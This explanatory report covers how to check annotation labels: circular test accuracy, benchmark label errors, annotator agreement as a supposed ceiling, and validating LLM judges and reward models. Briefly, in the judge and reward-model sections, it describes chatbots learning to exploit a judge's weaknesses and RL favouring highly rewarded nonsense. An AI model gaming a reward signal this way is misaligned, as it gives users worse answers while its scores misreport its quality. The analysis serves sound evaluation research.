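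## Reading a model's test accuracy as evidence about its labels

After training a model on most of its labels, a team usually tests it on the rest. If the model matches 95% of the held-out labels, they weren't assigned at random. They may still be wrong, though, because a model can learn mistakes that follow a pattern. A team that treats high accuracy as evidence of good labels can miss these mistakes.

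### Why the test is circular

Suppose the two annotators who judged toxicity by swear words label 10,000 comments, and the team trains a model on 8,000 of them and tests it on the other 2,000. The swear-word rule is easy to learn, so the model may score close to 100% even though 30% of the labels are wrong. If careful readers label the comments instead, the model has to learn to tell friendly swearing from abuse and to spot polite threats, so it may score only 85%. A team that chose between the two sets of labels by test accuracy would choose the worse one.

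Holding out some labels is still useful, because a model that had only memorised its training comments would do badly on new ones. But it doesn't protect against the annotators' own mistakes, since the same people made the same mistakes in both parts of the data. In Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, annotators who overused one label inflated the model's accuracy in this way.

With two possible labels, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let e be the share of test labels that are wrong, r the share of correctly labelled comments that the model gets right, and s the share of mislabelled comments on which it repeats the annotators' mistake. Then

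measured accuracy = (1 − e)r + es

real accuracy = (1 − e)r + e(1 − s)

The measured figure exceeds the real one by e(2s − 1), so it is too high if the model repeats more than half of the mistakes and too low if it repeats fewer. If 6% of the test labels are wrong, four models might compare like this:

| Model | Measured accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 94% | 100% |
| Right on all correctly labelled comments, repeats every mistake | 100% | 94% |
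| Right on 97% of comments, however they are labelled | 91.4% | 97% |
| Right on 95% of correctly labelled comments, repeats 60% of the mistakes | 92.9% | 91.7% |

The problem also occurs outside the extreme cases in the top two rows. The model in the bottom row appears to be 1.5 points better than the one above it but is actually more than five points worse.

### Patterns that belong to particular annotators

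A model can also learn the habits of individual annotators. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this in three datasets whose annotators wrote the items. MNLI has about 400,000 sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA are much smaller sets of multiple-choice questions. A few people wrote most of the questions in each, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

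The researchers used BERT, a language model from 2018 that was strong for its time. They added the writer's identity to each item's input, which should be irrelevant to the right answer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. BERT could also often identify the writer of a CommonsenseQA question from the text alone, at least for the five most productive writers.

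They then tested BERT on items by people who had written none of its training data, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of new writers. On the other two datasets, it fell by up to 10 points for some groups and rose for others.

A drop in accuracy might only mean that the new people wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of the items by each of a dataset's five most productive writers from the test set into the training set. If the questions were only harder, a few examples should have made little difference. On the two question-answering datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for every writer, so BERT's earlier errors came more from unfamiliarity with the writers' style than with their subject matter. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because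 that dataset is far larger and depends less on a few people.

An annotator who only chooses between "toxic" and "not toxic" leaves fewer personal traces in the data than one who writes whole questions. But if each annotator labels comments from a different forum, a model can recognise the forum and learn the habits of the person who labelled it. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets. This exposes personal habits, but not a habit that all the annotators share. If everyone on the team looks for swear words, the model will score close to 100% on labels from new annotators too.

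### Wrong answers in published tests

Researchers compare models on published tests, called benchmarks, and often treat the answer keys as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the first broad measurement of how many answers are wrong, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined ten well-known collections of images, text and sound. An algorithm used a model's predictions to flag labels in each collection that were probably wrong, and five crowdworkers then judged each flagged item (or a sample of them, for the two largest collections). They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five crowdworkers supported it.

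On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. The figure for ImageNet was 5.8%, but this counted only images that the algorithm had flagged. Experts who looked at a random sample of the unflagged images rejected the label on 16%, which would bring the total for ImageNet to nearly 20%. In more than half of those cases, the given label fit the image, but so did another.

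Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged but almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, was best at predicting the original labels but came 29th when scored against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models had learned the annotators' mistakes more thoroughly. Part of the reversal probably comes from the method, which favours ResNet models. The researchers checked images where ResNet-50's prediction differed from the label, and they counted a correction only if crowdworkers preferred ResNet-50's prediction.

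Recent audits of harder tests have found far more errors. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, 2026) checked two tests in which a system turns a question into SQL, the standard language for searching databases. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (*HLE-Verified*, 2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026) had physicists examine six physics tests, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The table covers the two database tests, the full exam and the three physics tests written by experts.

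| Test | Audit | Questions checked | Faulty | Order of models after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD Mini-Dev | Jin and colleagues | 498 | 263 | Shifts of up to nine places among 16 systems, on a sample of 100 questions from the larger BIRD set |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Jin and colleagues | 121 | 76 | Not tested |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Zhai and colleagues | 2,500 | 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain | Unchanged among seven models |
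| Its physics part | Ansari and colleagues | 98 of 202 | 86 | Unchanged among six models, apart from a tie |
| CMT-Benchmark | Ansari and colleagues | 50 | 30 | One of six models fell from first to third |
| CritPt | Ansari and colleagues | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unchanged among six models |

(Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, which doesn't affect scores.)

Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier audit, from July 2025, in which the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong.

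Errors remained in BIRD even after double-blind annotation and expert review, which should caution anyone who relies on double annotation. Many of them came from misunderstanding the data or the subject. For example, one question asks for enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the answer key also counts kindergarten.

The corrections also changed which systems looked best. Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the BIRD set, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. It had earned two of its original points by making the same mistake as the annotators, who had forgotten to exclude duplicates from a count. The sample is small, but its original version ranked the systems much as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation between the original and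 corrected versions was only 0.32.

Elsewhere, scores changed a great deal while the order of the models changed little. In Zhai and colleagues' audit, every model gained 8 to 12 points, so none gained much on the others. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to re-examine answers marked wrong on tests that ask questions about images. On one test, 28–48% of those answers were acceptable, depending on the model that gave them. But the order of the four models changed on only two tests, and on each of those, two adjacent models swapped places. A faulty answer key is therefore a more serious problem for measuring how good a model is than for choosing the best of several, though BIRD shows that it can also lead to the wrong choice.

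### Audits that check only the disagreements

Checking every answer in a test takes a lot of work, so auditors often start with the answers on which a good model and the key disagree. In October 2026, this method exposed errors in the answer key to a physics test. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the model's answer was correct in every one of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. No other agent solved the remaining problem either, and the researchers acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the terms in the question.

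On this test, agreement between the model and the experts is strong evidence that their shared answer is correct, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. Two people who make unrelated mistakes in a long calculation will almost never arrive at the same wrong number. But when comments can get only two labels, any two mistakes on the same comment match.

For this reason, checking only disagreements is risky on a two-way task. Suppose we test the model in the bottom row of the earlier table on 10,000 comments, 600 of them mislabelled, and it disagrees with the labels on 710. An expert examines those 710, finds that the model was right on 240 and corrects the labels. The measured accuracy rises from 92.9% to 95.3%, while the real accuracy is still 91.7%. The audit makes the estimate worse because the model repeats the other 360 labelling mistakes, so those answers are marked right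 and the expert never checks them. If the expert also checked a random 200 of the answers marked right, they should find about eight wrong labels.

Checking only the questions that one model failed can also favour that model over others. On four of their six tests, Ansari and colleagues checked only questions that GPT 5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, and removed the faulty ones. On one of these tests, PHYBench, GPT 5.6 Sol rose from last to first of three models, from 26.5% to 90.2%. Much of the rise is genuine, since in 40 of the 56 cases the auditors examined, the grading program had rejected a correct answer, often because it was written in a different form. But the corrected test leaves out faulty questions that GPT 5.6 Sol had missed and keeps any that only the other models missed. Since the three models finished within three points of each other, their new order is weak evidence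 of which is best.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* is a corrected version of a test about long documents. According to the 2026 paper describing it, the corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but scored zero on. Checking these questions is an efficient way to find errors, but the paper acknowledges that the error rate of the whole test "remains unmeasured".

### Is human agreement a ceiling for models?

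Many teams also treat the agreement between annotators as the highest score a model can reach. They reason that if two people agree on only 82% of comments, the right label for the rest must be unclear, so no model should be expected to score higher. A team whose model reaches 82% may then conclude that the task is solved and stop working on it.

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of this idea with the help of a professional literature search service. They quote six papers that assert it, some by leading researchers, but they found no source that had established it. They did find six papers describing 20 systems that had scored above human agreement, on tasks such as recognising medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in court testimony.

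This evidence is weaker than it looks from the count. The search was for counterexamples, so it can't show how common they are. Most of the comparisons also compare a model's F1 with the annotators' kappa, which is usually lower than F1 for the same labels. In the first table of this report, annotators A and B have a kappa of 0.6. If B were a model scored against A's labels, its F1 would be 0.8. Boguslav and Cohen reply that the two measures are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text. That doesn't apply to a yes-or-no question such as whether a witness is lying.

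The theoretical argument is stronger. If two annotators are each right on 90% of comments and err independently, they agree on 82%. A model that is always right agrees with each of them on 90%. It scores higher because a comparison between two people suffers from the mistakes of both, while a comparison between a person and a perfect model suffers only from the person's. More generally, a model with accuracy m agrees with an annotator of accuracy a on a share

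ma + (1 − m)(1 − a)

of the comments, as long as their errors are independent. With a = 0.9, this equals 82% when the model is as accurate as a person and rises to 90% when it is perfect. Noisy test labels therefore do limit a model's score, but in this case the limit is the annotators' accuracy, not their agreement.

It may seem odd that a model could become more accurate than the people whose labels it learned from. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show how it happens. In the simplest one, each item is a single number x, and both annotators label it positive with probability

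p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

so they are nearly certain about extreme items and close to guessing about those in the middle. One annotator labels half of 1,000 training items and the other labels the rest. A simple statistical model learns from all of these labels, and both annotators then label the same 100 test items. Over 100 repetitions, the average F1 between the two annotators was 0.58, while the average between the model and each annotator was 0.67. The corresponding kappas were 0.16 and 0.35.

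The model does better because it always predicts the more likely label. If each annotator would call an item positive 70% of the time, two annotators match on it with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, but a model that always predicts "positive" matches each of them 70% of the time. The model can learn the more likely label by averaging over many training labels, even though no single annotator gives it reliably.

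Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They made one annotator stricter than the other, varied how consistent both were, and withheld some of the annotators' information from the model. They also tested models that answered partly at random. In 46 of the 54 combinations, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. A difference in strictness helped the model, because it learned a standard between the two and so was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. Seven of the eight exceptions involved models that answered partly at random, and all eight involved models that lacked some of the annotators' information. Real models often lack such information, which may be why agreement between annotators has long seemed to be a ceiling on model performance.

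Low agreement is still a warning, because agreement helps predict how well a model will score even though it doesn't limit the score. In the simplest simulation, repetitions with higher annotator agreement also tended to have higher model scores, and Boguslav and Cohen found the same tendency across published systems.

### What a score above human agreement means

In these simulations, a model succeeds by matching the annotators, and there is no separate right answer. A score above human agreement shows that the model predicts one annotator's labels better than another annotator does. It also shows that the model is more accurate than the annotators if their errors are independent, but if they share errors, the model may only have learned those errors.

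The pair with shared errors from the section on thresholds is an example. Each annotator was 90% accurate, and they agreed on 90.5% of 10,000 comments, including 525 that both got wrong. Compare a perfect model with one that has learned all 525 shared errors but is otherwise always right:

| Scored against | Perfect model | Model that learned the shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's labels | 90% | 95.3% |
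| Final labels, after an expert settles the 950 disputes | 94.8% | 100% |
| Correct labels | 100% | 94.8% |

The perfect model scores slightly below human agreement, so a team might reject it as worse than a person. The other model scores well above human agreement, so it seems better than any human. Only the bottom row ranks the two models correctly. To fill it in, the team needs someone to label a random sample of the comments without seeing the annotators' labels or the models' answers.

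## Approving automatic judges and reward models by their agreement with people

If a model matches people's labels well, developers may use it to produce labels. Training a chatbot takes far more judgements of its answers than people can supply. Some developers use an automatic judge, a language model that grades or compares answers in place of people. Others use people's comparisons of pairs of answers to train a reward model, which can then score any new answer. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several answers to a prompt and train the chatbot to imitate it, or they can adjust the chatbot directly so that its answers score higher.

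Before relying on a judge or reward model, developers usually check how well it agrees with people. For a reward model, they calculate its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. For a judge, they may calculate percent agreement, kappa or the correlation between its scores and people's. All of these are averages over a test set, so a judge can do well on them but badly at the particular choices it has to make.

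### Picking one answer from several

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to the same prompt and a judge picks one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, March 2026) tested how useful a judge's agreement figure is for this task. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from two sizes of the Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The dataset also included a reference score for each answer, which Landesberg treated as the answer's true quality.

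He measured the judge's usefulness by its recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

A judge that picks at random has a recovery of 0%, and one that always picks the best answer has a recovery of 100%. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept, but its recovery was only 21%. It picked the best of the four answers for 31.6% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

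The correlation was misleading because it mostly measured whether the judge could tell one prompt from another. A judge might give 90 to every answer to an easy question and 30 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores would correlate strongly with quality if answers to easy questions were better. But it couldn't choose between two answers to the same question, which is all that best-of-n selection needs it to do.

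One can work out how much of the 0.47 came from each ability. Let b be the share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts and w the share that lies within them, with subscripts J for the judge and R for the reference. Then

r = √(b_J × b_R) × r_between + √(w_J × w_R) × r_within

In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The correlation within prompts was 0.27. The second term is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06, and the first term makes up the other 0.41. With the rest unchanged, a judge that could not compare answers to the same prompt would still have had a correlation of 0.41, and one whose scores followed the reference perfectly within each prompt would have had only 0.63.

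Ties also made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. At least two answers nearly always shared the top score, so the choice between them was random.

A small pilot found a higher correlation (0.70) but an even lower recovery (2.2%). One Llama model wrote all four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, supplied the reference scores. With so few prompts, the 2.2% is very uncertain. The 0.70 also measures agreement with another model from the same company, not with people, and models often share errors. Still, the set-up is close to how developers use best-of-n selection, where the answers usually come from one model and resemble each other.

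Five judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts from the main dataset:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The five judges ranked in the same order by overall correlation as by recovery, while within-prompt correlation swapped the second and third. Overall correlation was therefore a reasonable guide to which judge to choose, but a poor guide to whether any of them was good enough. Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, where the judge recovers roughly half of the possible gain, but he limits this threshold to data like his.

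The choice of test answers can also inflate the figure. For each prompt, the dataset had a fifth answer, which a model had written to be unhelpful. When Landesberg included it, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at comparing the other four. Recovery from separate scores was also much higher, at 87%, on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a published test for reward models. A team should therefore test a judge on the kind of answers it will choose between.

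### Remedies for best-of-n selection

The easiest remedy Landesberg tried was calibration, which replaces each of the judge's scores with the average reference score of the answers that received it, smoothed so that a higher original score never gets a lower calibrated one. Across the five judges, this raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Calibration can't put a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, so the judge still picks practically the same answers. This is a clear case of the weak form of Goodhart's law. A team that required a correlation of 0.55 to approve its judge could use calibration to reach it from 0.47 without improving the judge's choices.

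A second version of calibration also used the length of each answer. The correlation rose by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points, because length broke many of the ties. But the share of untied pairs ranked correctly fell by 3.7 points.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked much better, at least when there were only two. In 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 declared a tie in 3.9% of comparisons, compared with 59.8% when it scored the answers separately. On pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, it chose the better answer 78.5% of the time. It had been able to tell many of these answers apart, but the scores had hidden this. With four answers, though, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring and used at least twice as many tokens:

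| Test | Judge | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with an unhelpful answer, which raise both figures in the top row. GPT-5 scored 79.8% in the bottom row but 21% on the 5,000 prompts. That gap is too large to be chance, so the tests probably differed in some other way, and only figures in the same row can safely be compared. An earlier analysis of incomplete comparisons had found direct comparison better for four answers too. The evidence on best-of-four is therefore mixed, and a team has to try both methods on its own prompts.

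Scoring each answer five times and averaging the scores also helped modestly. On 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, and the judge's accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. Another version rescored only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close. It reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20.

Landesberg also tried sending a quarter of the prompts to a better judge. Choosing those on which the first judge's top two scores were closest was hardly better than choosing at random, because the top two were nearly always tied. Asking the first judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score and sending on the prompts with wide intervals worked better. This achieved 26% of the possible improvement over random choice, even though the intervals contained the right value only 74% of the time.

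All these results concern a fixed judge that picks from existing answers. Landesberg did not train a model on the judge's choices. If a developer did so over many rounds, the model could also learn to write answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses, an effect his figures do not measure.

### When more than one rating is defensible

A judge can also appear worse than it is when the people it is compared with had to choose between two reasonable ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater may consider several ratings correct. Most validation data comes from forced choice, where raters may give only one. If people and a judge would accept the same two ratings but tend to pick different ones, their match rate is low even though they agree on which ratings are reasonable.

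Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are plainly toxic, 50 are plainly harmless, and people consider either label reasonable for the other 30. When they have to choose, they call all 30 "not toxic". Judge A sees every comment exactly as people do, but calls the 30 "toxic" when it has to choose. Judge B thinks the 30 are plainly harmless and also misses ten of the toxic ones. The results are:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
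|---|---|---|
| Match rate with people's forced choices | 70% | 90% |
| Match rate when everyone gives all reasonable labels | 100% | 60% |

A team that compared forced choices would approve B. But if the team wanted to hide every comment that someone could reasonably call toxic, it would need to hide 50, and B would find only 10 of them.

Guerdan and colleagues use the term "response set" for all the ratings that a rater considers reasonable. They propose asking both people and the judge for response sets, calculating how often each rating appears in them for each item, and measuring the difference between people and the judge as the average squared distance between these frequencies. For the 30 borderline comments, "toxic" would appear in all the response sets from people and judge A, and in none from judge B.

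They tested this on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or factually consistent with its source, with nine commercial language models as judges. For each measure of agreement, they picked the judge it ranked highest and checked how well that judge filtered out the same items that people would, and how well it estimated how common a property such as toxicity was. Judges chosen by the standard approach did as much as 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets.

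An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared measures for choosing a judge. Those that reduce people's ratings to one label per item, including percent agreement, kappa and alpha, led to worse choices than those that compare the full proportions of ratings, even when few items had a second defensible rating. The best measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's proportions to the judge's. The same divergence in the opposite direction was less reliable. For the fluency of summaries, it favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated most accurately how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On other tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, kappa identified the best judge.

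The researchers had only forced choices from people for these 11 tasks, not response sets, so they assumed a probability β that a rater who chose the negative option, such as "inconsistent", would also have accepted the positive one. They then repeated the comparison for a range of values of β. They could measure the same probability for the judges, by asking them for both forced choices and response sets, and it varied widely, from 0.1 to 0.53 for fluency. People therefore quite plausibly differ from judges in this respect too, but the size of the loss in practice depends on β, which the study had to assume. The comparison also favours response sets to some extent, because the researchers used them to define success at both jobs.

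Guerdan and colleagues recommend first trying to remove the ambiguity, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both forced choices and response sets on a small sample, then use the results to correct the rest. In the researchers' experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete response sets. Raters need more effort to consider every option, so response sets may cost more.

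### Reward models and the models trained with them

The best test of a reward model is the quality of the chatbot a developer trains with it, but a full training run is expensive, so developers usually measure the reward model's accuracy on pairs instead. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts the outcome of training in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.

They could not compare chatbots with true human preferences, which nobody can write down as a formula, so they used a reward model as the standard instead. They trained ten reward models on the same kind of preference data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the copy's accuracy on prompts from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench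 2. They also optimised a language model once for the copy and once for the standard, measured both improvements by the standard, and divided the first improvement by the second.

Accuracy was a useful but inexact guide to the outcome. The rank correlation between them was 0.75 when the reward model only chose the best of n answers, and 0.61 when the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The correlation also varied with the type of prompt, and was only 0.15 under reinforcement learning when accuracy and outcome were both measured on mathematical prompts.

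Some loss is unavoidable because optimisation favours answers with lucky errors in their scores, which is regressional Goodhart. Wen and colleagues calculated how large it should be if a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They solved their equations numerically, but the result has a simple form. If A is the accuracy on random pairs, the share of any rise in the score that is a real improvement is

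sin²(π × (A − ½))

With 75% accuracy, half of the rise is real, and with 90% accuracy, about 90% is. Some experiments followed this curve, but others were far from it. With one reward model as the standard, true quality hardly fell however hard the researchers optimised for the copies. With another as the standard, true quality eventually fell for nearly all the copies, including some about as accurate as the first model's copies. Random noise alone can't explain this difference, so other kinds of Goodhart effect probably contributed.

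This can happen when a reward model gives its highest scores to a rare kind of bad answer. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers contain confident nonsense, and that the reward model scores these above all others but ranks the remaining answers perfectly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one nonsensical answer, so the model's accuracy on random pairs is about 98%. But if it is used to pick the best of 16 answers, the pick is nonsense 15% of the time, and with 100 answers this rises to 63%. Reinforcement learning could also make the chatbot produce such answers more often, because they receive the highest rewards.

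Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Consider a chatbot that gives a good answer with probability p and a bad one otherwise, where the reward model scores them r₁ and r₂. Its average score is p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂. Training changes an internal number θ, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and the average score rises with θ at the rate

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

If a reward model's scores for a good and a bad answer differ by 1, training pushes the chatbot towards the good answer 100 times as strongly as if they differ by 0.01. A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly and still train the chatbot very slowly, while one that ranked 90% of pairs correctly with wide gaps could produce a better chatbot in the same time. Multiplying all scores by 100 would not help if the gaps were wide on some prompts and tiny on others. Some training methods rescale the scores for each prompt separately,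 which evens out the gaps but also magnifies differences that are only noise.

Other experiments cast doubt on accuracy as a target. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) trained language models with reward models of different accuracy. The reward models scored the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers. The best language models came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. Separate, highly accurate models graded the results, so the finding depends on those graders being right. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites this experiment, the one by Wen and colleagues and one other study as evidence that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger language models.

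Accuracy can still rule out poor candidates, but a rank correlation of 0.61 or 0.75 is too weak to choose between two reward models with similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues found that a test with five answers per prompt predicted the outcome slightly better than one with two, but for reinforcement learning the advantage disappeared once they accounted for the extra comparisons annotators would have to make. A more direct check is to have each remaining candidate score, say, 16 answers from the chatbot, and have people compare the candidates' top-scoring answers without knowing which candidate selected them. This needs no training, and it exposes answers that a reward model overrates.

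### The alternative annotator test

Teams that want a model to take over labelling from people also need a way to decide whether it is good enough. A kappa of 0.6 between the model and the majority label doesn't settle this, because on a hard task a person might do no better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each annotator in turn. The procedure is:

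1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels it too.
2. The team sets one annotator aside. For each item, it checks whether the model or that annotator matches the remaining annotators better.
3. It calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
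4. It tests whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance ε. The allowance reflects the fact that a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every annotator, and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

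Suppose the team sets aside annotator A and compares A with the model on 100 comments. The model matches the other annotators better on 12, A matches them better on 15, and 73 are ties. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 85% and A's is 88%. With an allowance of 0.1, the model's share must be significantly above 78%. The p-value is about 0.09, so the model narrowly fails. With an allowance of 0.2, the p-value is below 0.001 and the model beats A.

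The outcome can thus depend on the allowance, which the team chooses. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly all of the models passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify. A team should choose the allowance before seeing the results, for the same reason that it should choose its agreement coefficient in advance.

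The researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. At least one model passed on each of nine datasets, in some cases only after seeing a few examples of people's labels. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68% of the time, while the experts matched each other 66% of the time. A team that looked only at those two figures might have considered GPT-4o as good as an expert.

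Success also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Passing therefore justifies using the model in place of another annotator of the same kind only for the question tested and for similar items. It doesn't show that the model is better than people, since the allowance lets it be somewhat worse. To claim that, a team has to set the allowance to zero and use known correct answers.

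Rare labels cause the same trouble here as they do for percent agreement. In a collection of summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, one of the weaker models, also gave the top score nearly every time, and it was the only model to pass on consistency. Overall, its ratings of the summaries had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's ratings. A team would presumably want a judge to find inconsistent summaries, and a judge like this is of little use for that. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

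The test depends most on its annotators. The paper proves that, for a choice between labels, the ideal model under its measure always gives the annotators' majority label. If three annotators judge toxicity by swear words, a model that does the same gets a perfect result. In the earlier example, a model that labels every comment correctly would match them on only 70% of comments, while each annotator matches the other two on 100%. The difference of 0.3 is larger than any of the suggested allowances, so the accurate model fails.

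Careless annotators cause a different problem, because a model can be more reliable than they are and still not be good enough to use. In simulations, a model that was much more reliable than the annotators passed even with no allowance. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately recruit weak annotators to get a model approved. They ask researchers to report the annotators' agreement and qualifications, and to use a smaller allowance and more items when agreement is low.

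In a variant of the test, one expert labels the sample as a better standard, and the team checks whether the model or the ordinary annotators match the expert more often. With the swear-word annotators, a careful expert would reverse the result, because the correct model would match the expert on every comment and the annotators would match on 70%.

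## Checking labels with several measures

A careful expert can expose mistakes that annotators share, but expert time is expensive, so a team should run cheaper checks first. Suppose two annotators have each labelled the same 10,000 comments as toxic or not toxic. They agree on 9,000, and a senior colleague has settled the other 1,000. Both labels are about equally common, so kappa is 0.80. The team can check the result in six steps, with roughly these costs on top of the original 20,000 labels:

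| Step | Extra work |
|---|---|
| 1. Sort disputes by cause | Two people read 100 disputed comments |
| 2. Break the agreement figure down | Computing only |
| 3. Relabel some comments later | 400 labels (200 comments, both annotators) |
| 4. Audit a random sample | 400 expert judgements |
| 5. Estimate each annotator's errors | 1,000 labels from a third annotator |
| 6. Test against an outside outcome | One training run, plus collecting the outcome |

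### Sorting disputes by cause

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems. They recommend identifying the source before acting, because the same low agreement can require different remedies depending on its source.

| Source | What went wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | A tired annotator looked only for swear words | Retraining, feedback or, if necessary, removal |
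| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the case | The guidelines don't mention insults quoted from someone else | Better instructions or categories |
| Impossibility | The item contains too little information | A possible threat appears without the message before it | Add context or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The answer depends on personal values or beliefs | People differ over a joke about religion | Better instructions or categories |
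| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator gave the label | A chatbot answered a survey about what people find offensive | Remove those annotators' labels |

When a task is subjective, better instructions help only if all annotators are meant to apply one policy. Problems with annotator identity are unusual because the label itself may look reasonable, so the team has to check who produced it.

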